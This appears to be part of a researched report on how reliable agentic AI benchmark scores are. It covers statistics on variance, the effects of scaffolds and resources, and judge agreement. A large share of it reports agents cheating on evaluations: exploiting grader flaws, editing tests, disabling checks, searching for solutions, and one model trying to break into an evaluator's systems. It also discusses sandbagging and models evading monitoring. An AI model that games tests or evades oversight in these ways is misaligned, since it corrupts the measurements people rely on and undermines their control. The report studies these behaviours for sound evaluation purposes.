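Some cases are harder to classify. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents were meant to use a known vulnerability to produce a stated effect on a server. GPT-4o produced the effect with a cruder attack that did not use the vulnerability, and the grader passed it. The instructions had not said that the agent must use the vulnerability, so this is cheating under METR's definition only if a gap in the grader counts as a bug. In another case, o4-mini had to fix a fault that was triggering a check in the code, and it disabled the check instead. The patch alone does not show whether it was aiming at the tests or making the sort of bad repair a careless programmer makes.

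NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, asks only whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent and treats what the model understood as a separate issue. This is the better rule for deciding whether a score is accurate, and it makes GPT-4o's pass invalid. It is too broad for judging conduct, since an agent can violate an intention nobody told it about.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

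In May 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit of how easily agents could exploit ten popular benchmarks. The team first sorted the causes of known incidents into eight classes of design error. They then built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and write a working exploit. The exploit had to go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a test.

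BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, a mixed set of tasks, where its exploit worked on less than 90% of them. BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws. Most affected either one task or the whole benchmark, and a single benchmark-wide flaw can be enough to make every score on that benchmark unreliable.

| Design error | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
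|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| The agent can reach the reference answers | MLE-bench, WebArena |
| The grader runs material that the agent supplies | NetArena, AgentBench |
| The agent's text can influence a model acting as judge | None |
| The grader matches text too loosely | WebArena |
| The grading logic checks less than the task requires | MLE-bench |
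| The grader trusts output that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | None |

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but rerunning BenchJack revealed new ones. That round more than halved the number of exploitable tasks in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks in these four were still exploitable, and BenchJack could exploit none in WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to basic design choices that patching the code cannot undo, such as running the agent and the grader together.

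A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit, and a different attacker might still find one. BenchJack had an advantage over most agents because it studied the benchmark's code before attacking. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave models only the task description. Across five command-line benchmarks, the models could exploit 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. The two studies tested different sets of benchmarks, but the lower figure is probably closer to what an agent could manage in an ordinary test.

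### Whether real scores were inflated

The Berkeley audit shows that agents could get false scores on these benchmarks. Whether published scores were inflated depends on how often models cheat when nobody asks them to and whether evaluators catch them.

Some published scores were wrong. IQuestLab had to correct its SWE-bench Verified result, and Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes several invalid entries on its leaderboard. One company's agent downloaded solutions from the internet, and Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those trials to zero. In two other cases, the people submitting the agent were responsible. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, and another had uploaded the tests with its agent, which it said was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed both entries. Both kinds of invalid score would mislead a buyer comparing agents, but only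 the downloading is evidence of how an agent behaves.

The rate of cheating varies greatly between tests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in more than 30% on a set of AI research tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) later tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These attempts did not necessarily inflate AISI's published results. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* states that staff review transcripts by hand and that, to the best of AISI's knowledge, no successful cheating remains in its reported scores.

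Kouremetis and colleagues found much higher rates of cheating when they ran 22 models on 23 Cybench hacking challenges with web search available. In the baseline condition, 78 of 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating, and every model cheated at least once except one that passed no challenges. But nearly all the cheating involved web search, and the baseline instructions did not forbid searching for solutions, so much of it might count as permitted under METR's definition. These passes are still poor evidence of hacking skill.

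Kouremetis and colleagues found an average pass rate of 41.5%, which fell to 26.1% after they removed every pass that involved cheating. As with retrieval on SWE-bench Pro, this 15-point gap probably overstates the inflation, because some models might have solved the challenges anyway. When the team told the models to solve the challenges legitimately, the clean pass rate rose to 36.0%, and with a sterner warning it was 34.4%. Compared with these rates, the original score was only about 5 to 7 points too high. GPT-5.4, whose score the team describes as inflated fivefold, had 2 clean passes in the baseline and 9 with the milder instruction. The team ran each combination of model, challenge and prompt only once, and estimates that chance alone could change a model's total by about four challenges.

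### CheatBench

Other tests are designed to provoke cheating. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents on ten kinds of work. In most of them, the instructions make clear that the agent should do the work itself, but the files contain a clue that leads to an answer it should not use. In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what is visible in it, but the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read that file, but not if it only notices the clue.

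An unsuccessful attempt counts on some tasks, and several attempts in one run count only once. Reading just the first lines of an answer often counts, even if the agent later admits it or discards what it read. A language model usually judges each run from the full transcript, but for some tasks a program does so from recorded actions. The overall rate is a plain average of the ten categories. One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's views, so the average is not strictly a share of runs.

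| Agent | Overall | Mathematical research | Client work | SWE-bench Pro tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 55% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | 94% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 40% | 5% |
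| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | 55% | 15% |

CheatBench measures what agents do when honest attempts keep failing and an answer is available. In about half of its categories, honest work cannot achieve the result the agent is told to aim for. For example, the checker for a jigsaw-counting task rejects the true number of pieces, and the one for protein design accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. The results are useful because people do give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible. But most tasks are possible, so the results don't estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

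The last column is more relevant to published coding scores because it covers 20 real SWE-bench Pro tasks and shows how often models deliberately searched for the existing fix. Its rates for Fable 5.1 and Astra are close to those Luo and colleagues found on the same benchmark. GPT-6 Sol has one of the higher overall rates but did not cheat on any of these tasks, so an overall cheating rate is a poor guide to how much a particular score is inflated.

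### How wording changes the rate

Phan and colleagues repeated the tests on four agents with a short reminder added to the prompt. They either told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, or wrote "Don't cheat!" Astra's rate fell from 47% to 4% with the first reminder and 3% with the second. Fable 5.1's rate fell from 46% to 16% and 13%. But Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate rose from 75% to 80% with the first and fell only to 59% with the second, so a reminder that works for one model may do little for another.

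The task description can have as large an effect. In a separate chess test, the original prompt told the agent that the test measured its ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do without help. Astra sought help from a chess engine in 90% of 20 games. When Phan and colleagues changed that wording to refer to playing "with other players", the rate fell to 15% for Astra and from 30% to zero for Fable 5.1. An agent told to beat the best algorithms may reasonably conclude that an engine is allowed, so a confusing instruction probably explains part of the original rate.

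The scaffold also affects how often a model cheats. Muse Spark 1.3's cheating rate averaged 42% across nine categories with its developer's own software and 97% with Terminus 2. A cheating rate, like a capability score, therefore describes a model in a particular set-up.

Forbidding a shortcut can also lead models to look for another. Under the sternest warning in the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents searched the test system for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched the test system before began to do so.

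### Finding cheating in transcripts

Evaluators look for cheating in transcripts, which can be too long for a person to read in full. Kouremetis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge and found that it often missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands and phrases. When the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reconsidered the case in context, and a person reviewed any that remained unresolved.

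CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a reviewer model that flags too much and refining its instructions after people check the results. CAISI combines the verdicts of several reviewer models and gives them the intended solution, which made them much more reliable on hacking challenges. Stating the rules more clearly in the task prompt also reduced false alarms.

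Human checks matter most when cheating is rare. If a share *r* of runs involve cheating, and a judge catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *w* of the others, the proportion of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)w}$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of runs that involve cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If 10% of all runs involve cheating, two-thirds of the flagged runs do. If only 1% of all runs involve cheating, about 15% of the flagged runs do, and an evaluator who failed every flagged run would mostly be failing honest runs.

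Missed cases are harder to measure. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had already found, but a new method of cheating could escape both the people and the monitor. AISI therefore treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. Even so, reasoning can help a judge detect cheating. In *Terminal Wrench*, a study of exploitable command-line tasks, removing the reasoning lowered a judge's detection score from 0.97 to 0.92. This score is the chance that the judge rates a random cheating run as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5.

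### Measurement error and misconduct

Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score it. METR and Terminal-Bench normally count it as failure. In the baseline results of the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 8 of the 23 challenges without cheating and 11 by cheating, and it cheated but still failed on the other 4. Its score is therefore 8 out of 23 if cheating counts as failure, and 19 if passes by cheating are accepted.

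| Treatment of runs with cheating | Score |
|---|---|
| Accept the passes | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Count them as failures | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| Discard them | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Run again with an instruction not to cheat | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Run again with a sterner warning | 14 of 23 (61%) |

METR faced the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is why its estimates for that model were so far apart. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable on a leaderboard, where it stops models from gaining by cheating. In a test of dangerous abilities it can be a mistake, because a model that took a shortcut may have been able to do the task without it. An inability argument based on the 35% would have badly underestimated Opus 4.8. Blocking the shortcut and rerunning the test gives better evidence than any rescoring of the old runs.

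These runs are also evidence of how a model behaves, which is a separate question from whether its score is accurate. GPT-4o's unintended attack in CVE-Bench made the score wrong but is little evidence of misconduct, since the model had not been told to use the intended vulnerability. In SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, CAISI found models editing the test files, which did not affect their scores because the grader restores those files before running them. An evaluator deciding how closely to supervise a model should take such attempts into account, even though one interested only in capability could ignore them.

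The most serious case AISI reports would also have had no effect on a capability score. AISI had set up one hacking task incorrectly, so no agent could solve it. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, unlike the one in OpenAI's July evaluation, in which agents broke into another company's systems.

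A low rate of cheating is harder to interpret. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of misconduct, since they might have learned to hide it.

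## Whether the same test gives the same result again

Even an honestly obtained score depends partly on luck, because an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A developer or buyer who relies on a score needs to know how much it would change on a rerun.

A test is reliable in this sense if it gives about the same score each time. People also call an agent reliable if it succeeds every time, which is a different property. An agent that passes each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified on half its attempts would usually score between 46% and 54%, so the measurement would be fairly repeatable, but nobody could count on the agent to fix a particular bug.

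### Agents that fail the same way every time

An agent can also be consistent and wrong. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times each on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared how often they submitted a patch with how often the patch passed the tests.

| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed | Tasks with five patches, all failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
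| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures. They account for 95 of GPT-5's 139 failed runs. A company that monitors only whether its agent finishes the job would miss all of them. Prompting barely changed GPT-5's pass rate, which was 44.4% without extra instructions, 46.0% when Mehta told it to explain the bug before editing any code, and 44.0% when he told it to write a failing test first.

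The five failing patches for a task resembled one another much more than patches for different tasks did. Mehta concludes that the agent misread the issue in the same way each time. That may be right, but the similarity is weak evidence for it, because any two attempts at the same bug tend to change similar code.

Faulty tests could also make an agent fail a task every time. Eight of the 50 tasks were never solved by any model, which is about the number of faulty tasks one would expect from OpenAI's audit. However, faulty tests cannot explain most of GPT-5's silent failures, because another model solved at least 11 of those 19 tasks at least once.

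### How much a score varies by chance

The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. If an agent passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the score. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval is about ±3.5 points. For a score of 60% on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard error is 5.2 points and the interval is about ±10 points. If a developer's policy required safeguards at 65%, the developer could not safely conclude from that 60% score that its model was below the threshold.

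Leaderboards often rank models on very small gaps. Terminal-Bench 3.0, which has 74 tasks, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 33.8%. The gap is equivalent to less than half of one task, and each score has a standard error of about 5.5 points.

Running the same tasks again changes the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run of the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's word choice. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

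Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it does nothing about the choice of tasks. If an evaluator runs each task *k* times, the standard error becomes

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{n}}$$

where *B* is the variance in the agent's success rate from one task to another, and *W* is the average variance between attempts at the same task. The two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so with one run the formula is the same as before.

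*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has enough repeated runs to estimate both. It tested 12 models on 100 everyday personal-assistant tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. It based the tasks on more than 10 million real user requests and gave the agent a median of 188 files to work with, some out of date or contradictory. The models ran in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model could not be run in one of the scaffolds, so the total was 53,100 runs.

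GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, 62.5%. It passed at least one of three attempts in 75.1% of cases and all three in 48.8%, so its results were mixed in 26.3%. An agent with success rate *q* on a task gets mixed results in three independent attempts with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*), so *W*, the average variance between runs of the same task, is a third of 26.3%, or about 0.088. That leaves about 0.147 for *B*, the variance in success rates between tasks. This split is approximate because the figures combine different scaffolds and effort levels. On 100 tasks, the standard error would be 4.8 points with one run, 4.2 with three and 3.8 with an unlimited number. After the first few runs, an evaluator would learn more from new tasks than from further runs.

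New tasks help less if they resemble the old ones. An agent that knows Django well has an advantage on every Django task, so those tasks are not independent evidence of how well it would do on other projects. A standard correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between results on tasks from the same project, and *m* is the average size of the group a task belongs to, counting every task equally. If 250 of the 500 tasks came from Django and the other 11 projects shared the rest equally, *m* would be 136. A correlation of just 0.01 would then widen the interval from ±3.5 points to about ±5.4. The true correlation may be higher or lower, and the correction matters only to someone who wants to apply the score beyond those 12 projects.

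### How much the set-up changes

Running a test more times cannot correct for differences in how two evaluators set it up. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*.

In ShellBench, the choice of scaffold explained 16.5% of the variation in scores among the five best models, but only 0.4% among all 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds. Averaged over those 11 models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by only 2.4 points. The models' own averages ranged from 19% to 62%, and such a wide range makes any other influence look small. Changing the scaffold could also reverse the order of the best models. Astra was 4.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi, and 7.6 points behind it in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

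OpenClaw had the highest average of the five, 0.01 points ahead of Pi. Several members of the ShellBench team maintain OpenClaw, so they had an interest in the ranking, but they also report that it is fragile. When they rescored the same work without the criteria on citing sources and spotting outdated information, OpenAI's Codex moved from fourth place to first.

The scaffolds in ShellBench all let the agent work through commands and tools. Scaffolds that differ more can change scores more, as in MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of them on the first try with the OpenClaw scaffold but 39.2% with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, according to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026). With the simpler set-up, GPT-5.4 came first at 58.4%. Much of OpenClaw's advantage came from ready-made instructions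 for common chores. On tasks without such instructions, most models did worse with OpenClaw than with the simpler set-up, so the higher score could mislead a buyer with unusual work.

Computing resources affect the results of agentic tests because the agent runs programs during the task. If its container has no spare memory, a brief spike in use can end the attempt. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) warns that differences in resources can change scores by more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. The company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allocations, and scores differed by 6 points between the largest and smallest, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Increasing resources up to three times the specified amount mainly prevented accidental failures. Increasing them further let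 agents solve tasks they could not solve before, which in effect makes the test easier.

**Time limits** have a similar effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks where agents repeatedly ran out of time. The time limit also includes time the agent spends waiting for the model's server or installing software, so a slow server can lower a capable model's score.

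*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of Terminal-Bench, found that more than half of all failed attempts ended when time ran out. The share was 68% for agents in Claude Code and 18% in Gemini CLI, so the same time limit can affect scaffolds very differently. Allowing up to 32 times as long removed nearly all the timeouts, except for some small models. Agents still failed many tasks, mostly for reasons other than time. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that would not affect the final scores.

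**The model provider** matters most for models with public weights, which many companies host. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports, from Epoch AI's charts, that GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers cut replies short or refused requests because of rate limits. Epoch AI counted an error as a wrong answer after three retries, so part of this gap comes from the service rather than the model's answers. Such errors have more chances to occur in an agentic test than in GPQA, because an agent calls its model many times in one task. MiniMax, an AI developer, says its model scored 23 points higher on τ-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one.

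Results on τ-bench also depend on which model plays the simulated customer. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which changing that model shifted agents' success rates on the retail tasks by up to 9 points.

### Succeeding on every attempt

An average score does not tell a company whether it can leave an agent unattended. Yao and colleagues used a stricter measure in τ-bench, called pass^*k*, which is the share of tasks an agent passes on all of *k* attempts. If the agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

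$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

A related measure, pass@*k*, counts a task as passed if the agent succeeds in at least one of *k* attempts, and would be almost 100% here. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so pass@*k* is the better guide to many dangerous abilities. For an airline whose agent handles thousands of refunds, pass^*k* matters more.

The average score alone does not determine pass^*k*. An agent that averages 90% has a pass^8 of 43% if it has a 90% chance of passing each task on every attempt, but 90% if it always passes the same tasks and always fails the rest. Real agents fall somewhere in between. In ShellBench, Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts and passed all three attempts on 48.8% of tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 24%.

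That is still fewer than half the tasks, and this model had the highest average score. Across all the models and scaffolds in ShellBench, agents passed 44.4% of attempts but passed all three attempts on only 28.2% of tasks. In MacAgentBench, the best set-up solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts and 58.6% all four times.

ShellBench's grading partly explains the low figures. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files it used to decide. It chose correctly in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 passed, mostly because the others didn't name all the required files. Some users need those sources, but a user who only wants a suitable restaurant would find the agent far more dependable than its score on this task suggests.

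### A wider measure of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also want to know how a system behaves when something goes wrong. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. An earlier review had found errors in the other 24.

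Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also tried five rewordings of the instructions, changed the format of tools and data, and introduced faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 20%. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task and had a language model look for broken rules. From these runs they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- **Consistency** remained low. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, even when the team set the temperature to zero. Small rounding differences and changes in server load can still alter a model's output at that setting.
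- **Robustness** was high for technical faults and changes of format, but many agents did worse when the team merely reworded the request.
- **Predictability** improved in one respect. The confidence of newer models matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, though, they were no better at telling which particular answers were wrong.
- **Safety**, which here means avoiding harmful mistakes, also improved. The newest models broke fewer rules, and incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation.

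The overall reliability score is an equally weighted average of the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because a good average could hide a rare disaster. They found that two years of large gains in accuracy came with only small gains in reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

The way they measure consistency makes this contrast less surprising. If an agent passes a task on a fraction *q* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*q* − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0.36 if it passes four times out of five, and 0 if it passes half the time. A model that starts to solve some hard tasks occasionally will therefore lose consistency on them, although it has become more useful. This may also be one reason small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues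 suggest another reason, that larger models can approach a problem in more ways.

The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each. With only 26 tasks, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of almost 10 points. The finding that agents often fail tasks they can solve is better supported than any ranking of individual models.

### When the judge is inconsistent

A language model graded 90 of ShellBench's 100 tasks, so its mistakes also affect the scores. Koc and colleagues had people grade 290 criteria without seeing the model's verdicts. They obtained reference verdicts for 278 of the criteria, and the model agreed with 89.9% of those verdicts.

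Raw agreement can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. Two judges who each pass 90% of the work at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. In ShellBench, chance would have produced about 60% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.75. Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to deploy a system. Alpha is a related statistic that also works when there are more than two judges or some verdicts are missing. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban selected, 26 gave no measure of agreement corrected for chance.

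Small grading errors add up in ShellBench because an attempt has to meet every criterion, and the median task has seven or eight. People confirmed 94% of the judge model's passes on single criteria. If its mistakes were independent, people would confirm all seven passes on a seven-criterion task only about 65% of the time. The mistakes probably cluster on a few difficult criteria, which would make the true figure higher, but nobody checked whole submissions. The judge was also sometimes stricter than people, who confirmed only 64 of its 80 fails.

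The judge was not always consistent either. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, 6 received both a pass and a fail. If those 40 are typical, some of Astra's apparent inconsistency came from the grading. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the 12 models tested, so it graded its own work. Koc and colleagues mention the alternative of using several judges from different developers, which would reduce the risk of favouritism.

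### The smallest difference worth acting on

For two independent scores near *p*, the difference has to exceed about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This is stricter than necessary when both models attempt the same tasks, because hard tasks lower both scores. An evaluator with the results for each task can instead count the share *d* of tasks that only one of the two models solved. The difference then has to exceed about $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$.

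| Number of tasks and typical score | Only the totals are known | One model alone solved 10% of tasks | One model alone solved 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 80% | 5 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| 89 tasks, 60% | 14 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 74 tasks, 34% | 15 points | 7 points | 10 points |

These figures are for one run per task, with the same scaffold and limits for both models. Repeated runs lower them somewhat, and similarities between tasks raise them. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a summary of Anthropic's experiment, recommends scepticism about any difference below 3 points unless the evaluators document their set-up. That threshold is lenient, given the 6-point gap in the experiment. If the scaffolds differ too, even a 10-point lead may be due to the scaffold.

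A buyer comparing two models on 500 tasks should ignore a lead of less than about 3 points, even if both models were tested under matched conditions. On a benchmark of fewer than 100 tasks, the buyer should usually look for a lead of at least 7 points. When the lead is smaller than these thresholds, price is a better reason to choose. The three best models in ShellBench were within 1.1 points of one another, but Koc and colleagues estimate that an attempt cost $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol. At those rates, choosing Astra would add about $91 per 100 attempts for roughly one extra success.

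## Whether a low score shows that a model cannot do something

A model may be able to do much more than its score suggests, even when the score is accurate and repeatable. This matters most for the inability argument, in which a developer cites a low score as a reason for not adding safeguards. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a guide to arguing that a model cannot manipulate people, points out that tests of dangerous abilities assume the model is performing as well as it can. Evaluators try to bring a model close to that level through elicitation, which means prompting it well, giving it tools and sometimes training it further.

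One genuine success shows that an agent has an ability. If an agent fails, it may lack the ability, but there are at least six other explanations:

| Explanation | What happens | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold or prompt | The agent lacks a tool or starts on a poor approach | Try other scaffolds and prompts |
| Small budget | The agent runs out of time or tokens while still making progress | Raise the limit and see whether the score keeps rising |
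| Refusal | The model openly declines to do the task | Count refusals, or test a version that does not refuse |
| Broken task | Correct work fails, or nobody could do the task | Run the reference solution |
| Deliberate underperformance | The model could do the task but fails on purpose | Read its reasoning and vary its incentives |
| Recognition of the test | The model acts differently because it thinks the situation is not real | Compare its behaviour in more realistic settings |

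An agent may also just be unlucky. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26%. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* gives an example of a much stricter standard, 99% confidence that the success rate on each task is below 0.1%. An evaluator who saw no successes would need *n* attempts, where

$$0.999^n \le 0.01$$

which is about 4,600 attempts per task. At $10 each, the average that AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives for runs with a large budget, that would cost $46,000 per task. All those attempts would still share one scaffold, one prompt and one budget, so they could not rule out any of the explanations in the table.

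### Scaffolds and prompts

A specialised scaffold does not always improve a score. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, February 2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Claude Code for Opus 4.5 and with Codex for GPT-5, and found that neither specialised scaffold did better. One of METR's defaults is a very simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again.

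*Benchmarks as Software* reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2. Most of that gap closed when the agents had up to 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the extra time cut the gap from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was mainly slower, so an evaluator using only that scaffold and the standard time limit would have mistaken slowness for inability. Rerunning the failed tasks with more time is an easy way to tell the two apart.

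Prompts also need to suit the model being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and found that questions selected for one model could produce near-chance results from another. If a developer reuses last year's prompts on a new model, a low score may therefore reflect unsuitable prompts rather than a lack of ability.

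### Time and token budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) an agent may use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised those limits for six models on five benchmarks. It also summarised older parts of each transcript so the agents could keep working, and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget alone, compared with a budget at the top of the range that published evaluations use.

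| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two coding benchmarks are small partly because the largest published budgets are already generous. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

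Allowing models to submit more than once raised scores on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, where the larger token budget added almost nothing, the share of tasks solved rose by 14.4 percentage points between the first submission and the last. A score that has stopped rising with more tokens may therefore still rise with a different kind of help. Whether a test should allow repeated submissions depends on the real task. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked and try again, while a programmer who submits a faulty fix may not find out for weeks.

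The largest effects are on cyber tasks. AISI found that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled, so

$$s(B) = s_0 + g\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the score at budget *B*<sub>0</sub> and *g* is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the illustration of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If a policy required safeguards at 20%, this model would reach that level at about 14 million tokens, and a test that stopped at 2 million would suggest it was nowhere near.

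A fixed token budget affects the longest tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the limit was raised from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens. Among models released over the past year, the upward trend in this task length is about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a developer that never changes its budget will also underestimate how quickly models are improving.

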